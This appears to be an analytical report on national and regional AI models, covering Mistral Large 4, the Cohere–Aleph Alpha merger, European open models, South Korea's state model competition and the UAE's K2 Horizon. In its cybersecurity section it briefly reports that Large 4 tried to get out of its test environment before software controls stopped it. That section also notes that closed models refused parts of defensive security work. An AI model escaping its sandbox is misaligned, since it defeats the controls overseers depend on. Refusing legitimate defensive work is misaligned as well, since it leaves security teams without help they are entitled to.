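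Mistral's money comes partly from abroad. In September, Samsung led a round that raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, led the previous round. If the valuation includes the new money, the September investors together bought about 14% of the company, so Samsung can't have gained control through that round.

Mistral released the model in stages. On 6 October it opened a preview through its API, with automatic blocking of malicious requests. Security companies and state authorities got a second, private version with looser moderation so they could test what the model could do. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported at the launch that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral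 Large 4*.

The licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Users may retrain the model, change it and build it into commercial products. Only selling access to it is restricted, which makes the terms stricter than those for Large 3. The restriction does not affect a ministry that runs the model on its own machines. A small company without such machines has to rely on Mistral or on a cloud provider that has an agreement with Mistral. Microsoft was the first such provider.

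Few organisations own machines suitable for running the model. Compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, it takes up roughly 610 gigabytes, and Mistral recommends running it on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs. Lautier notes in *Mistral Large 4* that Apple's largest desktop computer, with 512 gigabytes of memory, can't hold this version. Outside developers have compressed the model to between 233 and 378 gigabytes, but nobody has published measurements of how much this reduces its quality.

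Mistral's documents also do not state how EU law classifies the model, news.at notes. The AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At Nvidia's stated peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second per GPU (at 16-bit precision), the 5 to 6 million chip-hours of the training run would allow at most roughly 5 × 10^25 operations. Large 4 therefore crosses the threshold if the run used more than a fifth of the chips' peak capacity, which it probably did, since many large runs do.

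### General ability and price

The preview ranked eighth among open models on version 4.3.2, behind seven Chinese models. Lautier ranks the finished model fifth. The difference may come only from how the models were counted. The Chinese models that Downing listed ahead of the preview came from four companies (Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek), so a list with one model per developer would put Mistral fifth.

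Mistral's claim to have the best open model from the United States or Europe held up on this index. The strongest American open model in Qubit's comparison, Inkling from Thinking Machines, had 25 points, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had 23. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială* reports that the American startup Reflection AI presented an open model the day before the preview came out and said it was comparable to Z.ai's older GLM-5.2. Mistral's claim needs checking against that model too. Large 4 had a smaller lead over models from other middle powers. Motif 3 from South Korea had 34 points, and K2 Horizon from Abu Dhabi had 31.

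The preview did much worse against closed models. Xataka's *Mistral da su mayor salto hasta ahora* reports a score of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same version, about 20 points above the preview's 38.4. The closest OpenAI model was GPT-6 Luna, a small and very cheap one, which scored 38.1.

Luna also weakens the argument that Large 4 is good value. Mistral first listed the preview at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, with a 50% launch discount. The finished model costs $0.70 and $2.10, so the discounted price has in effect become the normal one. This probably explains most of why the finished model costs about half as much per index task as the preview. Large 4 now costs about half as much as GLM-5.3. But Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Journal du Net, so a customer who doesn't need downloadable weights can get similar general ability for a seventh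 to a quarter of the price per token.

Qubit reports that the preview also produced two and a half times as much text as the median comparable model over the whole set of tests. One index task cost $1.13, nearly nine times as much as with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored higher. The finished model is still slow. At medium effort it takes 14.8 minutes per index task, compared with 1.7 minutes for Mistral Small 4, according to Artificial Analysis.

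### Law, finance and coding

Mistral's launch material put more weight on particular professions than on general ability. Journal du Net compared the preview with its rivals on four such tests:

| Test | Large 4 Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development (DeepSWE v1.1) | 61.7% | 74.1% | 69% | 69% | 74.2% |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 22.7% | 59.6% | 38.9% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
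| Financial analysis (Finance Agent v2) | 54.7% | 53.5% | 55.8% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Legal work (Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark) | 15.8% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 12.9% | 6.7% |

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that Large 4 matched the best-known closed models in finance. The table supports his claim, but it supports the same claim for all three Chinese models, because the test barely separates strong models and the five results are within 3 points of each other. Large 4 has a larger lead in legal work, where it did almost three times as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it completed fewer than one legal task in six, so a law firm could not leave this work to it unsupervised.

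Xataka also warns that Mistral's launch figures mix public benchmarks, other companies' evaluations and Mistral's internal tests. Buyers should give the internal tests less weight because outsiders cannot repeat them.

Mistral concedes that it trails in coding. The preview was last of the five on DeepSWE and also behind Luna, which scored 66%. The finished model is better. Lautier reports that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point above GLM-5.3, but the test has only 66 tasks, so that lead is smaller than the 1.5 points a single task is worth.

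The test's small size also helps explain why sources give different starting scores. Journal du Net puts the preview at 22.7%, Downing at 27% and Mistral at 28%. These scores correspond to about 15 to 18 solved tasks, a difference that could come from a different test set-up or from luck. The gain to 41%, or 27 tasks, is large enough to be real whichever starting score is used.

Mistral also says it worked on the quality of its French training data so that the model avoids phrasing that sounds translated from English. Journal du Net gave Large 4, GLM-5.3 and Luna the same four assignments and found that the Mistral model stood out for its French style and its security work but lagged in coding and analysis. One outlet's judgment on four assignments is weak evidence, but it covers writing in French, which the Intelligence Index does not test.

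### Cybersecurity

Large 4's best results come from the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find and fix security flaws when it has the source code. Artificial Analysis (2026) built it from three tests:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks. The model audits a real software project for a flaw in a described area, then repairs the flaw without breaking anything else.
- DeepsecBench-AA checks how many of the flaws that experts have confirmed in a piece of application code the model can find.
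- CyberGym-E2E-AA has 131 tasks on memory errors in programs written in C and C++. The model has to find the error, reproduce it and fix it.

The preview scored 82% on the CyberGym test, the highest result of any model at the time, according to Mistral. Downing gives 51% and 16% for the other two tests. The three scores average 49.7%, which matches the preview's published index score of 50. Without CyberGym, the average would have been about 34%.

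The test on which Large 4 did so well, CyberGym, uses tasks that Artificial Analysis drew from an academic dataset of 920 problems. The others, CWE-Bench and DeepsecBench, are private tests contributed by two partner companies, Collinear AI and Vercel. Developers can practise much more easily on problems like CyberGym's, which may explain the higher score. The model may also just be better at memory errors in C than at flaws in web applications, which are a different specialty. The weaker scores are more relevant to a security team that mostly maintains web applications.

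Refusals complicate the comparison with closed models. Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 37 of the 40 security-competition exercises in Cybench (93%), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do parts of the work. ITPro quotes Mistral's argument that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that the safety filters of closed models can block this. This is a good argument for a customer choosing a tool. But near-zero scores caused by refusals are not evidence about ability, so the Cybench result does not show that Mistral's model is more skilled than the American ones. Refusals by other models may also have helped Large 4 reach the top five on the Cyber Index, where Artificial Analysis records safety blocks separately from successes.

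Qubit reports that in June, American export restrictions led Anthropic to close its strongest models, including models with exceptional security skills, to foreign users for several weeks. Lample says that some of Mistral's customers could not use closed models to defend themselves, or could use them only in a limited way. Stock argues that nobody can cut off access to a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

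The same property makes the model harder to control. Mistral says that the finished Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure applies to the model as released, but anyone with enough hardware can train the refusals away, and the licence explicitly allows further training. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Stock also told Reuters that during testing Large 4 tried to get out of its test environment and software controls stopped it. Cybernews reports that he called this expected behaviour.

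Since August, Mistral has also sold access to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that scores higher than Mistral's own Large 4 on general ability and lower on the Cyber Index.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells AI to companies and governments that want to run it on systems they control. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Cohere's general-purpose models are called Command. Cohere designed Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from March 2025, to run on just two GPUs. Its successor, Command A+, scored 6 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 52 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

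Gomez spoke of rising demand for "frontier AI that's powerful enough to compete" when announcing the merger. Command A+ is far below that level in general ability, and no reasonable choice of version or effort setting would close the gap.

Much of what Cohere sells is for document search. Its recent releases include Embed 5, which turns documents into numbers so that a computer can find related ones, and Rerank 5, which sorts search results by relevance. In an office system that uses such tools, the language model writes its answer from the documents they find, so it needs less knowledge of its own. The Intelligence Index hardly tests such systems, so a product can be useful even if its language model scores low, but separate tests of document search are needed to show that the product is good.

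Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg, also moved away from competing with the largest general models. Its co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, says the company has concentrated over the past year on specialised models for governments and regulated industries.

The two companies announced their plan in April 2026 with the support of both governments, and signed a binding agreement on 16 September. Cohere says the combined company will be called Cohere, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, employ more than 1,000 people and keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre. Scheer is to become chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, is to become chief research officer.

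The deal values the new company at about $20 billion. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reports that Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is believed to be investing around $600 million, which would buy about 3% at that valuation. Schwarz had already invested in Aleph Alpha, so its final share also depends on how its existing stake converts. The merged company will offer its models on Stackit, Schwarz's cloud service, which gives Schwarz a commercial interest beyond its shares.

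When the companies signed the deal, it still needed final approval from regulators, and they expected to close it before the end of 2026. The merger will give them more staff, customers and money for the next model, but it won't raise the scores of their existing models.

Kolibri, Aleph Alpha's own recent model, has 78 billion parameters. The company compared it only with rivals from spring 2026, which is too old a comparison to support a claim about the end of the year. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has about a third as many parameters, scored one point higher than June's best open-weight model had on a nearly identical version of the Intelligence Index. A model that beat every spring model of its size could therefore have been well behind by the end of the summer. To judge Kolibri, a German ministry would need a test, preferably in German, against current models that it could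 also run on its own hardware.

### Models built for openness and language coverage

Apertus is the clearest example of a European model with a different aim. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 4,096 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, slightly more than Mistral used for Large 4, though of an older generation. The training text was about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

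The Swiss team published the weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore check what went into Apertus, which they can't do with Mistral's models. The team also restricted the data in ways that commercial developers rarely accept. It removed pages from websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even pages copied before the request. To make the model less likely to repeat its training text word for word, the team left a small share of tokens out of the error calculation during training, so the model never learned to predict them exactly.

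At launch, the Apertus team claimed results close to the best among fully open models on multilingual tests. That category is narrow because it excludes every model whose training data is secret, including those of Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. Apertus shows that a public institution can train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and document the whole process, but it was never a candidate for the frontier.

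The EU has funded several projects with similar goals:

- EuroLLM, from a group of universities and companies, covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The team trained it on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona and released versions with 9 and 22 billion parameters.
- TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, has 30 billion parameters and concentrates on smaller European languages. Tilde won two million GPU-hours on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland in an EU competition. It designed the tokenizer so that the same content takes a similar number of tokens in each language. With most tokenizers, a Latvian text breaks into more pieces than its English equivalent, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.
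- OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres under the leadership of Charles University in Prague, started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million.

Mistral's September funding round was about 80 times the OpenEuroLLM budget, so these projects are unlikely to match Large 4 on coding or science. They make more sense as public infrastructure. A Latvian or Maltese agency may get more use from a small model that it can inspect and that writes its language correctly than from a model with a higher score on English tests. Judging whether a particular project delivers that requires testing it in those languages against current commercial models, which have also improved in them.

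### Britain

No British-owned lab has released a general language model that competes with Large 4. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, but an American company owns it and directs Gemini from California. Stability AI, the best-known independent British developer of generative models, made its name with image generators, and its language models were small. Artificial Analysis's October ranking supports this. Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China with a score of 38, so no British model in the index scored higher.

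## South Korea

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched its "independent AI foundation model" project, in which companies competed for state-supplied chips. The ministry wanted one of the strongest models in the world, whereas European governments mostly fund models for openness and language coverage. The target was a home-grown language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

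### How the competition works

The five starting teams were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry planned to judge them about every six months, drop the weakest and give the others more chips, until two finalists remained at the end of 2026. Each finalist would have 1,000 chips for all of 2027.

The ministry supplied about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). These figures appear to be per team. The 2 million chip-hours Upstage used for Solar Open 2 equal about three and a half months of continuous running on 768 chips.

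Elimination rounds let a government postpone its choice until it has seen some models, but they split the chips in the meantime. Four teams with 768 chips each had about 3,070 in total, not far short of the roughly 4,000 that Mistral used for Large 4, but no team could use more than its own share. By September 2026 critics were saying that the project had spread its resources too thinly in the early rounds to keep up with the leading developers (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

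The first round ended in January 2026. LG AI Research had the best benchmark result, 33.6 out of 40, according to 서's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026). The ministry dropped NC AI and, under the independence rule, Naver Cloud. It then changed its rules to let in a replacement. The startup Motif Technologies won that place through a separate selection, so it did not compete in the first round.

### The four models of the second round

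The teams submitted new models for the second round, and the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test them. All four scores come from version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Strengths the ministry reported | Result in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | Mathematics, coding and agentic work in one model | Out |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | Very long inputs, use in the web portal Daum, work with a Korean chip maker | Through |
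| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | Mathematics, Korean, large commercial services | Through |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | Reliability and risk management | Through |

K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, which makes it the largest Korean model, according to 세계일보. It scored lowest of the four. Its best result was ninth place in the world on the part of AA-Omniscience that rewards a model for not making up facts. That result is evidence of caution more than of knowledge.

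A.X K2 reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It also scored 97.1% on a benchmark based on the 2026 AIME, matching the best models anywhere. The Olympiad result is more informative because the top models' AIME scores are too close to 100% to distinguish between them. SK Telecom has also put its models into large commercial services and tried them in defence, manufacturing, law and tax work.

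Solar Open 2 can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several hundred pages of documents and as much as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can still overlook important parts of a long document. The ministry's judges also liked Upstage's work with FuriosaAI, a Korean company that makes AI chips.

Motif built more of its model itself than the ministry required. According to OhmyNews, it developed its own architecture, tokenizer, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and kernels (the low-level code that runs the calculations on a chip). Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world when only each company's best model was counted.

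### How the ministry marked them

On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had come last and was out. The marks were out of 100:

| Part | Marks | Who or what decided | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | Intelligence Index (25) and a benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, a public body (15) | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | Ten AI specialists, with 15 marks for practical use in industry and plans to contribute to it | 28.8 | 2.4 |
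| Users | 25 | 49 professional users, such as heads of AI startups (15), and 185 members of the public (10) | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The user part was worth the fewest marks but separated the teams the most. It also most influenced which teams went through, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). A different team came first in each part, and the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that only slight differences separated the three winners.

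The ministry did not publish each team's marks, but the figures above largely explain how the model with the best index score came last. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about 4 marks, which is what would happen if the ministry multiplied each index score by 0.25. That formula gives Motif 11.75 marks, Upstage 9.25, SK Telecom 8.75 and LG 7.75, an average of about 9.4. The other 13.1 marks of the benchmark average must then have come from the Korean agency's test, which was worth only 15. All four models did fairly well on that test, so it probably did little to separate them.

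The formula also made the index worth less than its nominal 25 marks. The strongest model in the world, with 63 points in August, would have earned only about 16.

If Motif came first on benchmarks and LG came last, that would explain the 4.0-mark gap in the table. To finish behind LG overall, Motif would then have had to lose more than 4 marks to LG in the other two parts. The expert scores could account for at most 2.4 of those marks, so Motif must have trailed LG by more than 1.6 marks in the user scores.

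A different formula could have changed which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the best Korean model the full 25 marks and scaled the other three against it, Motif would have led LG by 8.5 marks on the index. The most a team could lose on the expert and user scores combined was 7.4 marks. Unless Motif did clearly worse than LG on the Korean agency's test, it could not have finished behind LG, and another team would have been eliminated. Neither formula is obviously right, which is a good reason to publish the formula along with the marks.

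### Motif's objection

Motif filed a formal objection, which it made public on 27 August. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the company asked for the detailed marks, the reasons for the expert assessments and an explanation of why those assessments conflicted with the index. It also asked whether the user tests were blind, meaning testers did not know whose model they were using. It did not ask to rejoin the competition.

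The most important question is whether the tests were blind. There were enough testers that a 5-mark gap is unlikely to be luck. If individual ratings varied by about a fifth of the scale, chance would typically shift the difference between two teams by well under one mark. So the gap probably came either from a real difference between the models or from something that swayed many testers the same way, such as recognizing the names LG and SK Telecom but not Motif.

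The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the participating companies and announced them publicly. It said it had raised the marks for usability in the expert part from 10 to 15 and allotted 25 marks to evaluation by real users because practical use matters in the project as well as performance. It said it had withheld individual marks because publishing them could harm the companies.

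There is a reasonable case for the ministry's weighting. A government that wants factories and offices to use a Korean model should care whether people find it useful, and before the results a ministry official had said the ministry was checking for models tuned too closely to particular tests. Motif 3 later lost many points when Artificial Analysis added tests of office work to the index, which supports this case a little. But the project's stated goal was 95% of the leading models' performance, and only 25 of the 100 marks depended on comparing the teams directly with those models.

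The ministry promised a final decision within 15 days. Motif remained excluded, and at the end of September the three remaining teams were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had conceded on the day of the objection that the government needed to reconsider whether a system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI trends change every three to six months.

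### "Third in the world"

When the ministry announced the August results, it said that South Korea ranked third after the United States and China, and that the gap between the best Korean model and the world's best had shrunk from 19 points in January to 16.

South Korea's claim to third place was sound on that date and that version of the index, because only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40 points. The claim didn't depend entirely on Motif, since even K-EXAONE 2.0, the weakest of the four, was ahead of the main European and Canadian models. Four teams at that level were better evidence of the country's ability than one would have been.

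South Korea held third place on the Intelligence Index for seven weeks, until the preview of Mistral Large 4 came out and beat the unchanged Motif 3 by 38.4 points to 33.6 on the 4.3 series. France then took third place on the index, although South Korea is still third in Stanford's count. A Korean official who repeats the August claim today would need to add the month and the index version, or cite Stanford's count instead.

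The claim about the gap has more wrong with it. The 16 points are the difference between Motif 3 at 47 and Claude Opus at 63 on version 4.1.1. That version did not exist in January, so the 19 points must come from an older one. How much progress the two figures represent depends on which one:

- On version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis introduced in January, the best models scored about 50. A Korean model 19 points behind had about 62% of the leader's score. Motif 3 had 75%, so the improvement would be substantial.
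- On the version before that, the best models scored around 70. A model 19 points behind had about 73% of the leader's score, and Motif 3's 75% would be almost no improvement.

Even these percentages are rough, since the index has no natural zero and the tests themselves changed.

The ministry also measured the gap with a model that it eliminated the same day. The best model still in the competition was Solar Open 2 with 37 points, 26 behind the leader. LG, which had led the benchmark marking in January, was 32 behind. To meet the 95% goal in August, a model needed about 60 points. (Money Today gives 57, which would be 95% of 60.)

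The ministry seems to have reached the same conclusion. At the briefing where Ryu said the gap had narrowed, he also said there was growing agreement on moving away from the competition and toward models comparable to the frontier.

### A separate frontier programme

The new plan first appeared in the budget proposal that the cabinet approved on 1 September. According to 서's September report, the ministry asked for 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion won for training data and 25 billion won for talent. The total is 4.675 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), roughly half of the ministry's AI budget for 2027.

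The chip money comes to 385 million won, or about $285,000, per chip. A single AI chip has usually cost far less, so the figure presumably also covers servers, networking and perhaps running costs. The data money is meant to buy about a trillion tokens, at roughly $590 per million. Text from the open web costs almost nothing by comparison, so the ministry probably wants licensed or expert-written material.

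Ryu explained the reasoning in an interview on 2 October (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether handing out more chips within the existing competition could close the gap. They broadly agreed that it had to concentrate resources instead, and Ryu said 1,000 chips per company would not be enough. Another reason for the change was Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April, after which, Ryu said, global competition had entered a completely different phase (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

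The programme's name is more ambitious than its goal. Ryu called it unrealistic to try to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. With about 5 trillion won from the state and matching private money, he thought South Korea could aim for a model close to the best Chinese open ones. In late October the best downloadable Chinese models scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the leader scored 58. A Korean model that matched either Chinese score would be a large improvement, but still well below 95% of the leader's score.

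The government will invest in exchange for equity, so it will own part of whatever it funds and share in any profits. In the existing competition, it supports teams without taking a stake. One option is a special purpose company, a firm set up only for this project, in which the government and several developers would hold shares. Bae told a parliamentary hearing on 23 October that the government had not decided whether to set one up.

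He also described an earlier plan to give the work to the competition's two finalists. The ministry dropped that plan because giving 10,000 or more chips to companies that had been getting about 1,000 each could look like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. It will choose through an open call instead. Ryu wants companies from outside the competition, including startups, to have a fair chance, which would seem to let Motif or Naver apply.

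### Doubts about running both

The ministry says the new programme does not replace the old one. The competition will continue to its third round, and Ryu said the two finalists could either join the frontier programme or adapt their models to particular industries. Bae argued that industry doesn't need a giant model for every task and often does better with one chosen for cost, speed and security.

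The two programmes' stated goals overlap, although that argument gives them different purposes. The frontier programme aims to come close to the best Chinese open models. Bae told parliament in October that the competition aims to bring its models closer to the open-weight models people use around the world, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public institutions would probably use its model rather than models from the older project's competition, so he doubted that the older project was worth continuing. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets and suggested upgrading existing models, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Choi also wanted the government to define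 its target, because the frontier will have moved by next year.

Lee Seong-yeob's objection is stronger for general chatbots than for specialised uses. A bank or an army may prefer a smaller model that it can run cheaply on its own machines, even if a stronger Korean one exists. It is less clear whether that justifies a state-run contest, since companies already build such models for their customers.

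The ministry had planned to pick the two finalists by the end of 2026 but has moved the decision to February 2027. It intends to choose the frontier programme's companies at about the same time, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would therefore have to finish their third-round models while preparing bids for a project ten times as large.

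Some critics blamed the original design more than the new plan. The government had said it changed the plan because American and Chinese AI had advanced. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that both were already advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". Still, the competition left the country with four large models and more trained people, which backing a single company might not have done.

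### The December budget vote

In parliament, members of the conservative People Power Party promised deep cuts to the frontier programme's 4.7 trillion won, which they described as support for particular groups, according to 송 (2026), in *野 예결위 "내년 예산안 구제불능…104조 미래대응기금 전액 국채 상환해야"*. One of them, Park Jeong-ha, said that 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion from private investors would create a company with 16 trillion won in capital (about $12 billion) that parliament could not control. Park also feared that the government would pressure companies to contribute.

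The concern about control arose because the government put the programme into a new Future Response Fund, which collects extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The government originally wanted the power to change the fund's main spending items by up to 30% without asking parliament. The parties lowered that limit to 20%, the usual level for funds of this kind, as SBS's *미래대응기금 신설·실거주 1주택 종부세 공제 14억…국회 통과* (2026) reports.

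The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with the agreement of the government and opposition parties, leaving the programme's funding almost unchanged. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and talent to start developing a top-class model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

The 4.6 trillion won may not be a cut from the 4.7 trillion in the headlines. September's three items add up to 4.675 trillion, which rounds to 4.7 and truncates to 4.6. The ministry released only about two pages on its final budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환'확대*, and gave chips, data and talent as a single sum. If that sum covers the same items as before, parliament cut at most about 125 billion won, less than 3%.

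The reported 6.4 trillion won drop in the new fund's project spending in parliament could mislead. 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026) attributes it largely to 11 projects, such as child allowances and marriage grants, that moved to other parts of the budget.

The vote allowed the ministry to open its call for applicants, which it had planned to do as soon as the budget passed. The programme should start in March 2027. The 11 trillion won from private investors is much less certain than the state's share. Without it, South Korea would have 10,000 chips but a far smaller budget than the 16 trillion won Park described.

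Researchers and companies also asked who would use the result. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies and buy their services instead of building public chatbots itself. The government took a step in this direction in its 2027 budget proposal, which included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a service that would offer the whole population a chatbot and AI agents based on Korean models. In August the ministry chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run it. The money would pay for renting about 2,000 B200 chips, twice as many as a team in the competition gets to train its model.

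## The Gulf, India, Japan and other countries

Outside Europe, Canada and South Korea, the United Arab Emirates probably has the strongest finished model of any middle power. Saudi Arabia, India and Japan also have serious developers, but their newest models seem to lack independent scores on the current Intelligence Index, so it is unclear exactly how they compare with Mistral Large 4.

| Country | Newest general-purpose model | Parameters (active per token) | Where its weights came from | Score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index |
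|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon 375B (September 2026) | 375 billion (23 billion) | Trained from scratch | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | humain-m3 (September 2026, preview) | 428 billion | Probably China's MiniMax-M3 | None |
| India | Sarvam 105B (February 2026) | 105 billion (9 billion) | Trained from scratch, according to the company | None |
| Japan | Fujitsu PHOTON 35B (December 2026) | 35 billion (3 billion) | Trained from scratch, according to the company | None |

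### K2 Horizon

The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026. The models are Emirati-owned, but some of the people who know how to build them live abroad, since the institute has researchers in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2026).

The institute made its first K2 Think by fine-tuning an Alibaba model, but it trained K2 Horizon from scratch on Nvidia H200 chips. According to the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the 375-billion-parameter flagship processed 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training run. A second stage used about 1.9 trillion more and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives an estimated training compute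 of about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Few developers have documented a claim of training from scratch this well. The institute published its training logs, 380 intermediate versions of the six models, most of the training data and the code, and released the models under Apache 2.0. According to the logs, the flagship's prediction error kept jumping during the main run, and the team went back to an earlier saved version 40 times.

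The last training stage depended on Chinese models. The flagship learned from 330 billion tokens of worked examples, which the team generated mainly by having DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 invent tasks and then solve them. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. This reliance on Chinese models doesn't prevent anyone from continuing to run K2 Horizon, because nobody can withdraw examples it has already learned from. But it is a weakness if the institute wants to overtake the Chinese models, since imitation mostly passes on skills the teacher model already has.

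Before the October change of tests, the flagship scored 31, well above the median of 18 for open models of its size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. On version 5 it scored 18, compared with 26 for Large 4 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described Emirati models as "top-tier". That description is fair among open models from outside China, but not among models in general.

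The institute's own comparison looks more favourable, partly because of the rivals it chose. The technical report compares the flagship with four open models, including China's GLM-5.2, and three closed ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5), none of which was its maker's strongest. K2 Horizon beat all four open models on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of working with many software tools, with 65.3% against 59.9% for GLM-5.2. It did much worse on CritPt, the physics test, with 8.6% against 20.9% for GLM-5.2. The report names expert-level science as the main gap.

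The flagship is also unusually good at admitting ignorance, which the team trained it to do. On AA-Omniscience it answered only 23% of the questions correctly, against 43% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, but it scored 75 for not making things up, where Luna scored 7. With the weights of version 5, those results would add 6.0 points to K2 Horizon's index score and 4.6 to Luna's, though the set of questions has changed slightly since. The test may therefore account for about a third of K2 Horizon's 18 points.

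### The 36-billion-parameter MoVA model

The most original member of the family is K2 Horizon MoVA, which stores 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. Attention is the step in which each token gathers information from earlier ones. Most mixture-of-experts models split up only the other main part of each layer. MoVA, short for "mixture-of-value attention", also splits the component of attention that determines what information a token passes on. Each such layer has 64 versions of this component and uses 4 per token.

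The team could test the design fairly because it had trained an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same 22 trillion tokens. MoVA uses one-seventh as many parameters per token, yet both models scored 25.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, MoVA scored 58.6% and the ordinary model 62.6%. This work is good evidence that the institute does original research, wherever its models rank.

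IFM goes further on the model's download page, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, where it describes "frontier-class results" and says the model outscores others up to 15 times its size on agentic and reasoning benchmarks. The model 15 times its size is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the table on the same page, MoVA beats Nemotron on two of nine measures, one of tool use and one of command-line work, and loses on all three tests of scientific reasoning.

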